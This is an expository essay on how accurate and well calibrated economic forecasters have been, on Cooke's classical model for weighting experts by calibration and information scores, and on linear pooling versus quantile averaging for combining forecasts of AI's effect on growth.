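Recessions are temporary, but a change in the productivity trend can throw off forecasts for many years. Such a change is also closer to what AI might cause. CBO identifies three of these changes in American output per hour since the Second World War.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, % a year | Forecasters' response |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 2.8 | |
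| 1974–1996 | about 1.5 | Most expected the old trend to continue, so they overestimated economic growth in the late 1970s |
| 1997–2005 | more than 3 | They underestimated the new trend for several years, so their growth forecasts were too low |
| 2006–2022 | 1.4 | CBO and the Federal Reserve have tended to overestimate growth since 2000 |

In the 1970s and again in the late 1990s, forecasters effectively assumed that the recent trend in output per hour would continue. The second mistake was large, since output per hour rises by 14% in nine years if it grows at 1.5% a year, and by 30% if it grows at 3%. CBO says such shifts come from investment, education and innovation, which are hard to forecast, and that the causes become easy to identify only several years later.

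Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, created in 2010, kept forecasting that productivity growth would recover towards its rate before the financial crisis, about 2% a year, and productivity kept falling short. In November 2017 it cut its forecast by about 0.7 percentage points a year, and in November 2025 it cut again, to 1.0% a year. These errors were not independent, because they came from one wrong assumption that forecasters gave up slowly, even though every year brought new evidence against it.

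Official growth forecasts have sometimes been too high and sometimes too low. CBO (2017) found that it tended to overestimate economic trends over the longer term, and the five-year forecasts in the table above were too high on average. Some recent forecasts have been too low. In *Hubris in Scorekeeping*, a commentary on CBO's record, libertylensecon points out that CBO projected in 2018 that growth would average 2.0% a year to 2024. Growth averaged 2.5%, despite the pandemic. That half-point error is less than half of CBO's root mean square error over five years.

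CBO's current forecast already allows for AI. CBO (2026) expects growth of 1.8% a year in 2027 and 2028, and lists generative AI among the things that raise productivity. Its February slides (CBO, 2026) project the same rate for 2027–2036.

### Forecasts about earlier technologies

Few forecasts of a single technology's economic effect are precise enough to check. Computers are the best test case, because CBO attributes much of the 1997 acceleration to information technology and firms' heavy investment in it. Economists knew about the technology, since firms had been buying computers for decades before 1997, but they still missed the acceleration for several years. The fast growth ended in 2006, not long after economists had adjusted to it.

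In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the leading economies would be four to eight times as high and people would work about fifteen hours a week. The rise in income per head in Britain and the United States is already within his range, but full-time employees still work more than twice as many hours as he expected. His income forecast implied growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year, roughly a continuation of the trend, while his forecast of working hours required a break with the past.

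Some predictions about automation can't be tested against employment figures. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. American employment has grown since then, but that does not refute their estimate, because they were estimating what machines would be able to do, not how many people would have jobs. The exposure figures in Acemoglu's formula have the same limitation.

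### How sure forecasters were

The US survey asks for probabilities as well as best guesses. Each panellist gives a probability to every range of possible growth rates, such as 0 to 1% and 1 to 2%, so researchers can compare the panel's confidence with its accuracy.

Sandy Campbell and Don Moore's *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* analyzes 16,559 forecasts made since 1968. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), forecasters were 53% confident in their accuracy on average but were correct only 23% of the time. Even those who were 100% confident were right only two-thirds of the time.

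The forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests, because about forty people answer the same questions each quarter and one surprise can make most of them wrong at once. Such surprises could account for some of the gap between 53% and 23%. They explain less well why forecasters who said they were certain were wrong a third of the time, since forecasters should allow for surprises before claiming certainty.

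*Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), by Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed and co-authors, is more useful for judging long-run forecasts because it separates forecasts by horizon. It uses the survey's probabilities for growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022 to calculate the variance each forecaster expected, then divides the squared forecast errors by that variance. If the forecasters were well calibrated, this ratio would average one.

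For forecasts one to two years ahead, the ratio was between two and four, so errors were about 1.4 to 2 times as large as the forecasters expected. If errors follow a bell curve, a range meant to contain the truth 90% of the time would contain it only about 75% of the time at a ratio of two, and 59% at a ratio of four. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio was below one, so the panel was more accurate than it expected. The pattern remains when the pandemic years are left out, but it is statistically clear only beyond six quarters for growth and at no horizon for inflation.

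Forecasters also differed greatly in how much uncertainty they stated. For next year's growth, the most confident gave standard deviations below one point through most of the period, while the least confident often gave more than two. Those who started out confident tended to stay that way. These differences were larger than any change in the panel's average over time, so a method that scores experts on calibration could use them to distinguish between forecasters.

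The evidence from the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters is thinner. Ren and Wang (2025), in *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, plotted the panel's best guesses against outcomes and found that experts usually adjusted their forecasts only after the economy had moved. The spread of guesses covered the actual figures best for GDP growth and worst for unemployment. This doesn't measure calibration, because the spread comes from best guesses rather than probability ranges.

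### Why forecasters stay close to the trend

One explanation is that forecasters revise too slowly. If they absorbed all the news at once, nobody could predict their next revision from their last one. But An and colleagues found that when forecasters changed a growth forecast by one point between October and the following April, they tended to change it by another 0.35 points in the same direction by the next October. The economist William Nordhaus had observed this habit in 1987, writing that "we break the good or bad news to ourselves slowly".

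Individual forecasters seem to make the opposite mistake and revise their forecasts too much. Broer and Kohlhas found this in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, and suggest that forecasters trust their own information too much. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) reach a similar explanation in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*. The average forecast can move slowly even when individuals overreact, because they notice different pieces of news at different times. Trusting their own information too much would also explain why forecasters' ranges are too narrow.

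Another explanation is herding. Clients may forgive a forecaster for a mistake that everybody made but not for being the only one to wrongly predict a recession, so staying near the consensus is safer. Herding fits the rarity of recession forecasts, but it fits the US survey less well, because the survey publishes individual forecasts without names and its panel is still overconfident. Herding also doesn't explain why some forecasters revise too much.

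The models forecasters use may matter too. Many are built to return to a normal growth rate, so they rarely produce big swings in either direction. An and colleagues lean towards this view because forecasters miss booms as well as recessions.

### Were the shocks unforeseeable?

Forecasters can reply that nobody could have predicted Iraq's invasion of Kuwait or the pandemic. An and colleagues tested this by leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, and forecasts of the remaining recessions were just as poor. This is weak evidence against the reply, because the remaining recessions can still have sudden causes and probably include many of those of 2009.

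A better test is whether forecasters allowed for shocks they couldn't predict. Maria can't foresee an accident on the way to the airport, but she can leave room for one in her range, and an economist can do the same. Output fell in 12% of the country-years that An and colleagues studied, so a forecaster with no special knowledge of a typical country in that group should put the 10th percentile for growth just below zero.

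Because shocks are unpredictable, forecasters can be excused for a wrong central forecast but not for too narrow a range. In the US survey, average uncertainty about growth fell from the 1980s to the early 1990s, as the economy became calmer, and doubled in 2020, after the pandemic had started. Forecasters in the European survey also raised their stated uncertainty in 2009, after the financial crisis. Both panels seem to have based their uncertainty mainly on the most recent events.

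The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) bases its uncertainty ranges on its past errors rather than on how confident its forecasters feel. In 2023, its central forecast was for growth of 1.9% a year over five years. The root mean square error of its past forecasts of this kind was 1.2 points, so it gave a two-thirds chance of growth between 0.6% and 3.1%. For 2026 alone, it gives a two-thirds chance of growth between 0.5% and 3.9%. This method allows for recessions and productivity shifts without predicting them, provided that future surprises are about as large as past ones. Researchers can also use the record of errors to test experts on questions with known answers.

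### Forecasting a break in trend

Forecasting that a trend will continue is usually accurate, because trends seldom break. The trend in American productivity changed three times in 75 years. If such changes arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any ten years is about a third. Only one of the three was upwards, which would make the chance of an acceleration about one in eight before considering anything specific to AI. These odds are rough because they are based on only three events, and because economists chose the dates of the changes afterwards.

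If AI does raise the trend, official forecasts would probably stay too low for several years, as they did in the late 1990s. CBO's projection of 1.8% a year is therefore only weak evidence that no acceleration is coming. A few good years would not be strong evidence of a lasting change either, because the forecasters who adjusted to the computer boom did so shortly before it ended.

The ranges in Karger and colleagues' survey look reasonable compared with past forecast errors. The median economist's percentiles for growth up to 2030 imply a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points, the same as CBO's root mean square error for five-year forecasts, so these economists do not seem to share the overconfidence of the US survey panel. However, their ranges include almost no extra uncertainty for AI, which ought to make the next five years harder to forecast than the average five-year period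 since the 1970s. For that reason, modestly wider ranges would be easier to defend.

Past forecast errors help much less with the outcomes that economists and the AI industry disagree about. A bell curve centred on 2.5% growth with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points gives growth above 7% a chance of about one in ten thousand. The typical economist in the survey put that chance at about one in ten for the late 2040s if AI advances rapidly. No official forecasting record includes a technology like the one in that scenario, so the probability has to come from expert judgement. The US survey panel's overconfidence is a reason to test each expert's calibration before relying on that judgement.

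## How does performance weighting score experts?

The best-known way to run such a test is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. Cooke set it out in his 1991 book, *Experts in Uncertainty*. The model is named for its resemblance to classical hypothesis testing in statistics. Analysts call the questions they want answered "target questions" and the ones they use to test the experts "seed questions."

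Each expert gets two scores on the seed questions. The calibration score measures how well the expert's stated probabilities match the results, and the information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. The analyst multiplies the two to get the expert's weight, but gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off.

### Seed questions and bins

A seed question should come from the experts' own field, and they should be uncertain of the answer. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, advise against almanac questions such as the population of Venice. Experts answer these no better than other people do, and how well they do on them doesn't predict how well they do in their own field. Forthcoming reports and unpublished data make better sources. In a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes, for example, nine experts estimated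 thirteen figures for 2006, such as the weight of fish landed, before government agencies had published them.

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, and ten is still the most common number. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer at least fifteen where time allows. They also advise asking seed questions in the same format as the target questions, since skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over to another.

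For each question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If the question is what percentage of a country's firms export, an expert might answer 30, 50 and 70. Those three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. The expert is giving a 5% chance that the true value is 30 or less, a 45% chance that it is between 30 and 50, a 45% chance that it is between 50 and 70, and a 5% chance that it is higher. The percentiles change from question to question, but the four probabilities stay the same, so an analyst can add up results from questions on different subjects, such as fish, money and disease.

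### The calibration score

If a well-calibrated expert gives 90% ranges for ten questions, about one true value should fall outside its range. If three do, the expert may be overconfident or unlucky. Colson and Cooke calculate that a well-calibrated expert would have three or more misses 7% of the time, four or more 1% of the time, and five or more 0.2% of the time. Each of these figures is a p-value, the chance of getting a result at least as far from what a hypothesis predicts as the one observed, if the hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the expert's probabilities are right.

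The calibration score is also a p-value, but it takes all four bins into account. The analyst calculates it as follows:

1. Count how many true values fell in each bin and divide by the number of seed questions, N. This gives four observed shares, s₁ to s₄.
2. Compare them with the stated probabilities, p₁ to p₄, which are 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The measure of the difference is the relative information, I = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄). It is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly and grows as they move apart. An empty bin adds nothing.
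3. Multiply I by 2N. If the expert's probabilities are right, and the questions are independent of one another, the result roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for differences that arise by luck. There are three degrees of freedom because the four shares must add up to one, so the first three determine the fourth.
4. Find the chance that a value drawn from that curve would be at least as large as 2N × I. That chance is the calibration score.

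Suppose experts A and B each answer ten seed questions. The true values fall 1-4-4-1 across A's bins and 3-2-2-3 across B's. Hanea and Nane also use these two patterns.

| Bin | Stated probability | A's share | A's term in I | B's share | B's term in I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the 5th percentile | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.069 | 0.3 | 0.3 × ln 6 = 0.538 |
| 5th to 50th | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.4 × ln 0.889 = −0.047 | 0.2 | 0.2 × ln 0.444 = −0.162 |
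| 50th to 95th | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.047 | 0.2 | −0.162 |
| Above the 95th | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.3 | 0.538 |
| **Relative information, I** | | | **0.044** | | **0.751** |
| **2N × I, with N = 10** | | | **0.89** | | **15.01** |
| **Calibration score** | | | **0.83** | | **0.0018** |

A scored 0.83, the highest possible score with ten questions, because ten true values can't split into 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. A score of 1 requires at least twenty questions. B's 90% ranges contained the true value for only four of the ten questions, and someone whose probabilities were right would do that badly about twice in a thousand tries. Hanea and Nane put B's score at around 0.01, but the formula gives 0.0018.

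The score falls very fast as misses increase. When misses are split evenly between the two sides, the score is 0.83 for two misses out of ten, 0.10 for four, 0.0018 for six and 0.000005 for eight. Uneven patterns also lower it. TU Delft's *Computing calibration scores*, a page from an online course, calculates a score of 0.19 for a pattern of 1-2-5-2.

An expert can also score badly when every range contains the true value. If nine of ten true values fall between the expert's 5th and 50th percentiles and one falls between the 50th and 95th, the score is only 0.024, because the expert's middle estimates were nearly always too high. This matters for economists, whose errors often go in the same direction for years. Ranges that are too wide also lower the score, but only slightly in a short test. An expert whose ten ranges all contain the true value, with five values below the middle estimate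 and five above, still scores 0.55.

The score depends only on which bin the truth fell in, so a true value just above the 95th percentile counts the same as one ten times higher. It also ignores how close the expert's best guess, the 50th percentile, came to the truth. Hanea and Nane explain that distances on questions with different units are hard to average. Cooke (2008) recalls in *Response to discussants* that he once tried weights based on how close the 50th percentiles came. The combined forecasts had better 50th percentiles but did worse on calibration and information.

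### The information score

Maria and the taxi driver were equally well calibrated, but his ranges for the drive to the airport were half as wide, so his information score was higher. This score measures how far an expert's distribution is from a flat one, in which every value in a plausible interval is equally likely.

The analyst first sets the interval for each question. It is the smallest one that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, if known, plus 10% of its length at each end. For a percentage the analyst can simply use 0 to 100. Next, the analyst spreads each expert's probability evenly within each bin, and then applies the same relative-information formula, this time comparing the bin probabilities with the bins' widths:

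information score = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the interval that the four bins take up. For the answer 30, 50 and 70, they are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The two outer bins contribute 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.3), or −0.18, and the two inner bins contribute 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.2), or 0.73, so the score is 0.55. An expert who answered 40, 50 and 60, a range half as wide, would score about 1.15, roughly double. The true value affects the score only through the interval. The analyst averages each expert's scores over all the seed questions.

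The information score depends on where the median falls within the 90% range as well as on how wide the range is. Hanea and Nane point out that an answer of 15, 17 and 75 also scores 1.15, though its range is three times as wide as 40 to 60, because it puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. The score also depends on the rest of the panel, because one expert's extreme answer stretches the interval and raises everyone else's score. Information scores from different studies therefore aren't comparable.

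### From scores to weights

Suppose A's information score is 0.5 and B's is 1.5, which means that B's ranges are about a third as wide as A's.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Product | 0.414 | 0.0027 |
| Share of the total, 0.417 | 99.4% | 0.6% |

These shares are the performance weights if the cut-off is low enough to include both experts. The analyst uses them to take a weighted average of the experts' probabilities, called a linear pool. B's narrow ranges add little to B's weight. To match A's weight, B would need an information score of nearly 230, about 460 times A's. Among 322 real experts whose scores Hanea and Nane plotted, information scores ranged from 0.25 to 3.81.

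Cooke designed the score so that calibration outweighs information. Within a panel, information scores usually differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude (Cooke 2022, *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*). In the Great Lakes study, calibration scores ran from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. Information therefore mostly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated, and an expert can't make up for bad calibration with confident forecasts. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* reports that only 140 of 530 experts in 49 studies since 2006 had calibration scores above 0.05.

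Another version changes the weights from question to question. It uses each expert's information score on the question instead of their average score, so experts who give a wider range on a question they know less about lose some weight on that question. This works only if experts can judge which questions they know less about, and Cooke reports anecdotal evidence that it works better as they get more training.

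### Where to set the cut-off

Cooke's theory calls for a cut-off above zero but doesn't say how high it should be. Analysts set it in one of three ways:

- **Fixed.** They choose a level such as 0.05 or 0.01. At either level A would get all the weight and B none.
- **Optimised.** They treat the combined forecast as if it were another expert and score it on the same seed questions. They try each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, and keep the one whose combined forecast has the highest product of calibration and information. For A and B there are only two options, both experts together or A alone.
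- **Inclusive.** They set it so low that everybody gets some weight.

Cooke recalls that the statistician Simon French suggested optimising, which usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Colson and Cooke found that a single expert received all the weight in 15 of 33 studies. Willy Aspinall, who has run many of these studies, prefers the inclusive approach. Cooke calls that approach "not really consistent with the scoring rule philosophy" but adds that it has worked well in practice.

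Experts with zero weight still affect the result because their answers help set the interval for each question. Hanea and Nane describe a study of ice sheets in which removing one zero-weight expert from the panel cut the combined forecast's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. Optimising can also fail, as in a defence study with thirteen seed questions where three experts tied for the best possible calibration score. Any cut-off that included one of them included all three, and their combined forecast scored worse than each of them alone.

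Cooke rejects skipping the cut-off and searching directly for the weights that give the combined forecast the best score. He argues that those weights often have little to do with how well each expert did, and that experts might adjust their answers to get a result they wanted.

### When honest answers pay

A scoring rule is a formula that gives a forecaster a score once the outcome is known. It is strictly proper if forecasters can maximise their expected score only by stating what they believe. The product of calibration and information has this property only with a cut-off, and only asymptotically, as the number of seed questions grows without limit.

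Luck evens out over many questions, so the same mismatch lowers the calibration score more as questions are added. If A's true values kept falling in the same proportions over 100 questions, 10-40-40-10, the relative information would still be 0.044, but 2N would rise from 20 to 200 and the calibration score would drop from 0.83 to 0.03. Given enough questions, an expert whose ranges are even slightly too narrow will fall below any cut-off. The cut-off is needed because information scores have no upper limit, so without a cut-off an expert could in principle offset any calibration score above zero by giving absurdly narrow ranges.

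With only ten seed questions, experts can raise their expected score by slightly overstating their certainty. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, simulated experts of known quality. On ten questions, a perfectly calibrated expert had an average calibration score of 0.44, and one whose 90% ranges contained the truth only 80% of the time averaged 0.36. Suppose an honest expert whose uncertainty follows a bell curve has an information score of 0.51. If the expert shrinks every range by 22%, so that it contains the truth 80% of the time, the information score rises to about 0.72, and the expected product of the two scores rises from 0.22 to 0.26. Larger exaggerations lower the expected product, which would be about 0.14 for an expert whose ranges contained the truth only 60% of the time.

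Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, raised a different problem in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), which asked whether the weights give experts a reason to be honest on each question. The property that Cooke proved concerns an expert's probabilities averaged over the whole set, so it doesn't guarantee this. For example, an expert might know only that ten percentages all lie between 2 and 98. This expert answers 0.5, 1 and 99 to four questions, and 1, 99 and 99.5 to another four, so that the true values are certain to fall in the two middle bins. For the last two, the expert answers 98, 99 and 99.5, and then 0.5, 1 and 2, so that one true value is certain to fall below the range given and the other above it. The pattern is 1-4-4-1, the calibration score is 0.83 and the information score is about 2.2. This expert would get more than four times A's weight despite knowing almost nothing.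 Any analyst would spot answers like these, but a milder version would be harder to catch.

Cooke replies that scoring each answer separately and adding up the results, as Clemen's concern suggests, rewards honesty but not quality. He compares two forecasters who each give 1,000 probabilities of rain. For the first, it rains on 5% of the days given a 5% chance, 15% of those given 15%, and so on. For the second, it never rains on days given less than 50% and always rains on the others. The second forecaster gets the better score on a standard item-by-item rule, 0.835 against 0.665, although the stated probabilities are badly wrong. The example is weaker than Cooke suggests, because the second forecaster separates wet days from dry ones perfectly, which would be very useful to anyone who had seen the record. But someone who took the second forecaster's 45% chance of rain at face value would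 carry an umbrella unnecessarily. The classical model takes experts' probabilities at face value, which is a good reason for it to put calibration first.

### Is a p-value a good weight?

Statisticians normally use a p-value to decide whether to reject a hypothesis, and they don't usually treat a p-value of 0.8 as twice as good as one of 0.4. The classical model does, because an expert's weight is proportional to their score. Calleo (2026) points out in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that the weights depend on the scores' numerical values and not only on their ranking.

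Among well-calibrated experts, much of the variation in calibration scores is luck. If an expert's probabilities are right and there are many seed questions, the p-value used as the calibration score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. So if two perfectly calibrated experts have the same information score and independent calibration scores, there is a one-in-three chance that one gets at least three times the other's weight. With ten questions the scores vary less, but in Cooke's simulation the perfect expert's score still had a standard deviation of 0.21 around its average of 0.44.

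Hanea and Nane describe two experts who give identical 5th and 95th percentiles on ten questions. Their 50th percentiles differ on only four questions, where one expert's 50th percentile is exactly the true value. The rules count a true value equal to the 50th percentile as falling in the bin below it, so this expert's true values fall 1-6-2-1 across the four bins and the score is 0.39, while the other expert scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts shouldn't read such differences as differences in skill, but the formula would still give the expert with four exact answers about half as much weight as the other.

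A p-value also depends on how many questions an expert answered, not just on how wrong the expert was. A's pattern scored 0.83 on ten questions and 0.03 on 100, although A was equally overconfident on both. Analysts therefore adjust for the number of questions before comparing scores across studies. Ten questions are also too few for the chi-square curve to fit well. A common rule of thumb is to have at least five expected results in each bin, but with ten questions the expected number in each outer bin is 0.5.

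Cooke accepts most of this. He says he uses the p-value to measure how well the data support an expert's probabilities, a use statisticians already know, and not to accept or reject anyone. He also argues that no theorem dictates how to combine experts. He compares the problem to designing a bicycle, which obeys Newton's laws but doesn't follow from them. He needed a score that falls steeply when an expert is badly calibrated, and the p-value does that. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, concede that the chi-square approximation is "not very good" with few questions, but answer that it can still detect large differences between experts, which are usually present. In most studies the best expert's calibration score is at least 10,000 times the worst's.

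This is a good defence when a panel contains people like A and B, since luck could hardly explain a gap that large, but it is weaker when the experts are closer together. In Cooke's simulation with ten questions, an expert whose 90% ranges contained the truth only 60% of the time beat a perfectly calibrated one 14% of the time, and had a 46% chance of passing a cut-off of 0.05. As a rule of thumb, Cooke says analysts need about twenty questions to tell that expert from a good one. Even fifty would not be enough to identify an expert whose ranges contain the truth 80% of the time.

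Economists may often fall in between, judging by the US survey panel's ranges for growth more than a year ahead. Ten seed questions would be enough to identify some of these forecasters but not others.

Luck in the scores matters less when all the experts who benefit from it are well calibrated, because whoever gets the most weight is still a good forecaster. But if two equally well-calibrated economists gave estimates of AI's effect that differed tenfold, as some published estimates do, chance differences in their scores could largely decide which estimate the combined forecast was closer to.

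## How should disagreeing forecasts be combined into one?

Besides weighting the experts, the analyst has to decide what to average. In the linear pool, which the classical model uses, the analyst averages the experts' stated chances that growth will be higher than any given rate. In quantile averaging, the analyst averages the experts' 5th percentiles, then their 50th, then their 95th. Some analysts take the median at each percentile instead of the mean.

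The two methods give nearly the same forecast when experts roughly agree, but they can give very different chances of an extreme outcome when experts form two camps.

### Two economists, two answers

Suppose Nora expects the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, and her uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Victor expects 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. An analyst who trusts them equally wants to estimate the chance that growth exceeds 10%.

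The linear pool averages Nora's and Victor's chances. Nora's is practically zero, because 10% is 7.5 standard deviations above her mean. Victor's is 50%, because 10% is the middle of his curve. The average is (0 + 50) ÷ 2, or 25%.

Quantile averaging takes a little more work:

1. Any quantile of a bell curve equals the mean plus z times the standard deviation, where z depends only on the level. For the 95th percentile z is 1.645, so Nora's is 2.5 + 1.645 × 1, or about 4.1%, and Victor's is 10 + 1.645 × 3, or about 14.9%.
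2. The average of the two is about 9.5%. At any level the average is (2.5 + 10) ÷ 2 + z × (1 + 3) ÷ 2, which is 6.25 + 2z.
3. That is the formula for a bell curve with a mean of 6.25% and a standard deviation of 2 points.
4. On this curve 10% lies 3.75 points above the mean, or 1.875 standard deviations. The chance of a higher value is about 3%.

| | Equal linear pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|
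| Mean | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Standard deviation | 4.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 1.2%, 4.4%, 13.8% | 3.0%, 6.25%, 9.5% |
| Chance of growth below 2.5% | 25% | 3% |
| Chance of growth between 5% and 7.5% | 8% | 47% |
| Chance of growth above 10% | 25% | 3% |

The linear pool works like tossing a coin to decide whether Nora or Victor is right, then drawing a growth rate from that person's distribution. Quantile averaging instead averages their growth rates at each percentile. It gives a 47% chance of growth between 5% and 7.5%, although Nora puts that chance below 1% and Victor at about 15%.

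The gap between the two methods depends on how far apart the experts are. If Victor expected 3% with the same standard deviation as Nora, the chance of growth above 5% would be 1.4% in the linear pool and 1.2% under quantile averaging. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, gives the general result. For two equally weighted experts, the variance of the linear pool is the average of their variances plus a quarter of the squared distance between their means. For Nora and Victor that is 5 + 7.5² ÷ 4, or about 19.1. The variance under quantile averaging is never more than the average of their variances and does not depend on the distance between their means. If Victor expected 20% instead of 10%, the standard deviation would rise from 4.4 to 9.0 points in the linear pool but stay at 2.0 under quantile averaging.

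Taking the median at each level can leave out one camp's view altogether. Suppose 60 economists all answer like Nora and 40 all answer like Victor. The median answer at every level is Nora's, so the combined forecast is her curve. It puts the chance of growth above 10% at practically zero, while the linear pool puts it at 20%.

### The evidence on quantile averaging

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) argue for quantile averaging in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* They show that averaging quantiles gives a forecast with the same mean as averaging probabilities (the linear pool) but is always narrower. They also compared the methods on forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, and quantile averaging did better whether the linear pool was overconfident or underconfident.

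A linear pool can be too wide even if everyone in it is well calibrated. Suppose Maria has checked the weather before the drive to the airport and the taxi driver has checked the roadworks. Their ranges for the travel time differ because each knows something the other doesn't. The pool adds their disagreement to the uncertainty each has already stated, so over many drives its 90% range contains the true time more than 90% of the time. Taylor and Meng consider this tendency to be too wide one of the linear pool's main weaknesses.

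Cooke tested quantile averaging on 49 panels from risk analysis by scoring the combined forecasts on each panel's seed questions.

| Across 49 panels | Equal linear pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Average calibration score | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Average information score | 0.49 | 1.03 |
| Panels with a calibration score below 0.05 | 2 | 28 |
| Panels with a calibration score below 0.001 | 1 | 15 |

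A perfectly calibrated forecaster would score below 0.05 in two or three of 49 panels by bad luck, so the linear pool did about as well as anyone could by that measure. Quantile averaging gave much narrower ranges that often missed the true value. In a panel on GDP with nine experts and thirteen seed questions, quantile averaging scored 0.0005 and the equal linear pool scored 0.06.

Analysts can't easily tell in advance when quantile averaging will fail. Cooke looked for warning signs in the number of experts, the number of questions and the narrowness of the experts' ranges, and found only weak relationships. Two of his panels contained experts whose ranges did not overlap. In one, quantile averaging scored 0.45, which is good. In the other, on oil, it scored about two in ten billion, while the linear pool scored 0.88.

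The two sets of results probably differ because they come from different kinds of experts. Most of Cooke's experts were overconfident. Their disagreement widens the linear pool, which offsets some of the overconfidence, and quantile averaging removes that benefit. Members of the US survey panel follow the same data and forecast the same few quantities every quarter, so their disagreement is a weaker sign of how wrong they might be. Cooke's calibration score also penalizes narrow ranges more heavily than many other measures would.

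Long-run forecasts of AI's effects look more like Cooke's cases. The survey panel was overconfident about growth more than a year ahead, and Nora and Victor disagree about how the economy works, so the truth may well lie near one of them and far from the other. That favours the linear pool, but its result depends heavily on the weights. The 25% chance of growth above 10% is half of Victor's 50%, and if he had a tenth of the weight it would be 5%.

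Quantile averaging is useful for interpolating between forecasts made for different conditions. Cooke gives the example of an analyst who needs a distribution for how widely a pollutant spreads at 15 kilometres from its source, but has expert estimates only for 10 and 20. A linear pool of the two could be more uncertain than the forecast for 20 kilometres, which makes no sense, so averaging the quantiles is better. Similarly, an economist with growth forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress could average their quantiles to estimate growth under progress halfway between them.

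### Averaging best guesses

Many analysts average experts' best guesses without collecting probabilities, as the Blue Chip consensus does for growth. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, advises against this because the errors in such guesses have fat tails. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme values are so common that the average may never settle as the sample grows. For example, the average of random numbers between 0 and 1 soon settles near 0.5 as more are drawn. The average of their inverses keeps jumping, because a number as small as 0.0001 becomes 10,000.

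In the conference paper *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) analysed 10,189 forecasts by 698 experts on 40 panels. He divided each error by the true value, so an expert who answered 30 when the truth was 10 had an error of 2. The running average of these errors kept rising as he added forecasts. Averaging the experts' best guesses was barely better than picking one expert at random.

Combining the experts' distributions and then taking the median can be more accurate than averaging the experts' medians. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) compared the two methods on 49 panels in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. The average error was 1,472 times the true value when they averaged the medians, and 3.8 times when they took the median of an equally weighted linear pool. One extreme guess can move an average by any amount, but it shifts the median of a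 pool only a little.

Those averages exaggerate the difference, because a few enormous errors dominate them. The geometric mean, which is much less sensitive to such errors, was 0.63 for averaged best guesses and 0.43 for the pool. Many of the largest errors come from questions whose true values were tiny. One average guess was off by eight orders of magnitude, which can't happen with a growth rate. Cooke's further claim, that adding experts makes an average of best guesses worse, rests on a weak correlation across the 40 panels.

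Other evidence suggests milder tails. In *Fat Tails in Human Judgment*, Lobo and Yao (2025) examined more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts from 73 data sets. Large disagreements with the consensus were clearly more common than a bell curve implies, but the distributions they fitted mostly lay between a bell curve and one with moderately fat tails, for which the average does converge as more forecasts are added. They suggest the midpoint between the mean and the median as a compromise.

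A few large numbers can greatly raise the mean of published estimates of AI's effect. The two highest on Cunningham's list, 18 and 30 points, would on their own put the mean of all fourteen above 3.4 points, which is higher than any of the other twelve. The median does not depend on how large these two are, so it would be the same if they were 3 and 4. A reader given only the mean or the median would not learn that the list contains two very different views of what AI will do.

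### What the AI survey's two summaries hide

Karger and colleagues used both methods. For their headline results, they took the median of each percentile across economists. They cite evidence from Lichtendahl and colleagues that averaging quantiles may be more accurate, but that evidence comes from ordinary GDP and inflation forecasts, and medians treat minority views differently than averages do. They used a linear pool to show disagreement, and they warn that they did not design it to be well calibrated.

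If AI advances rapidly, the 10th percentile for growth up to 2030 is 1.2% in both the headline forecast and the pool. The 90th percentile is 5.5% in the headline forecast and 6.4% in the pool. The difference is larger for later years. In the pool, economists give a 5.0% chance of growth above 10% a year in the late 2040s if AI advances rapidly, and AI experts give 10.4%. A bell curve fitted to the same economists' headline percentiles, which run from 1.0% to 7.0%, puts that chance below 1%.

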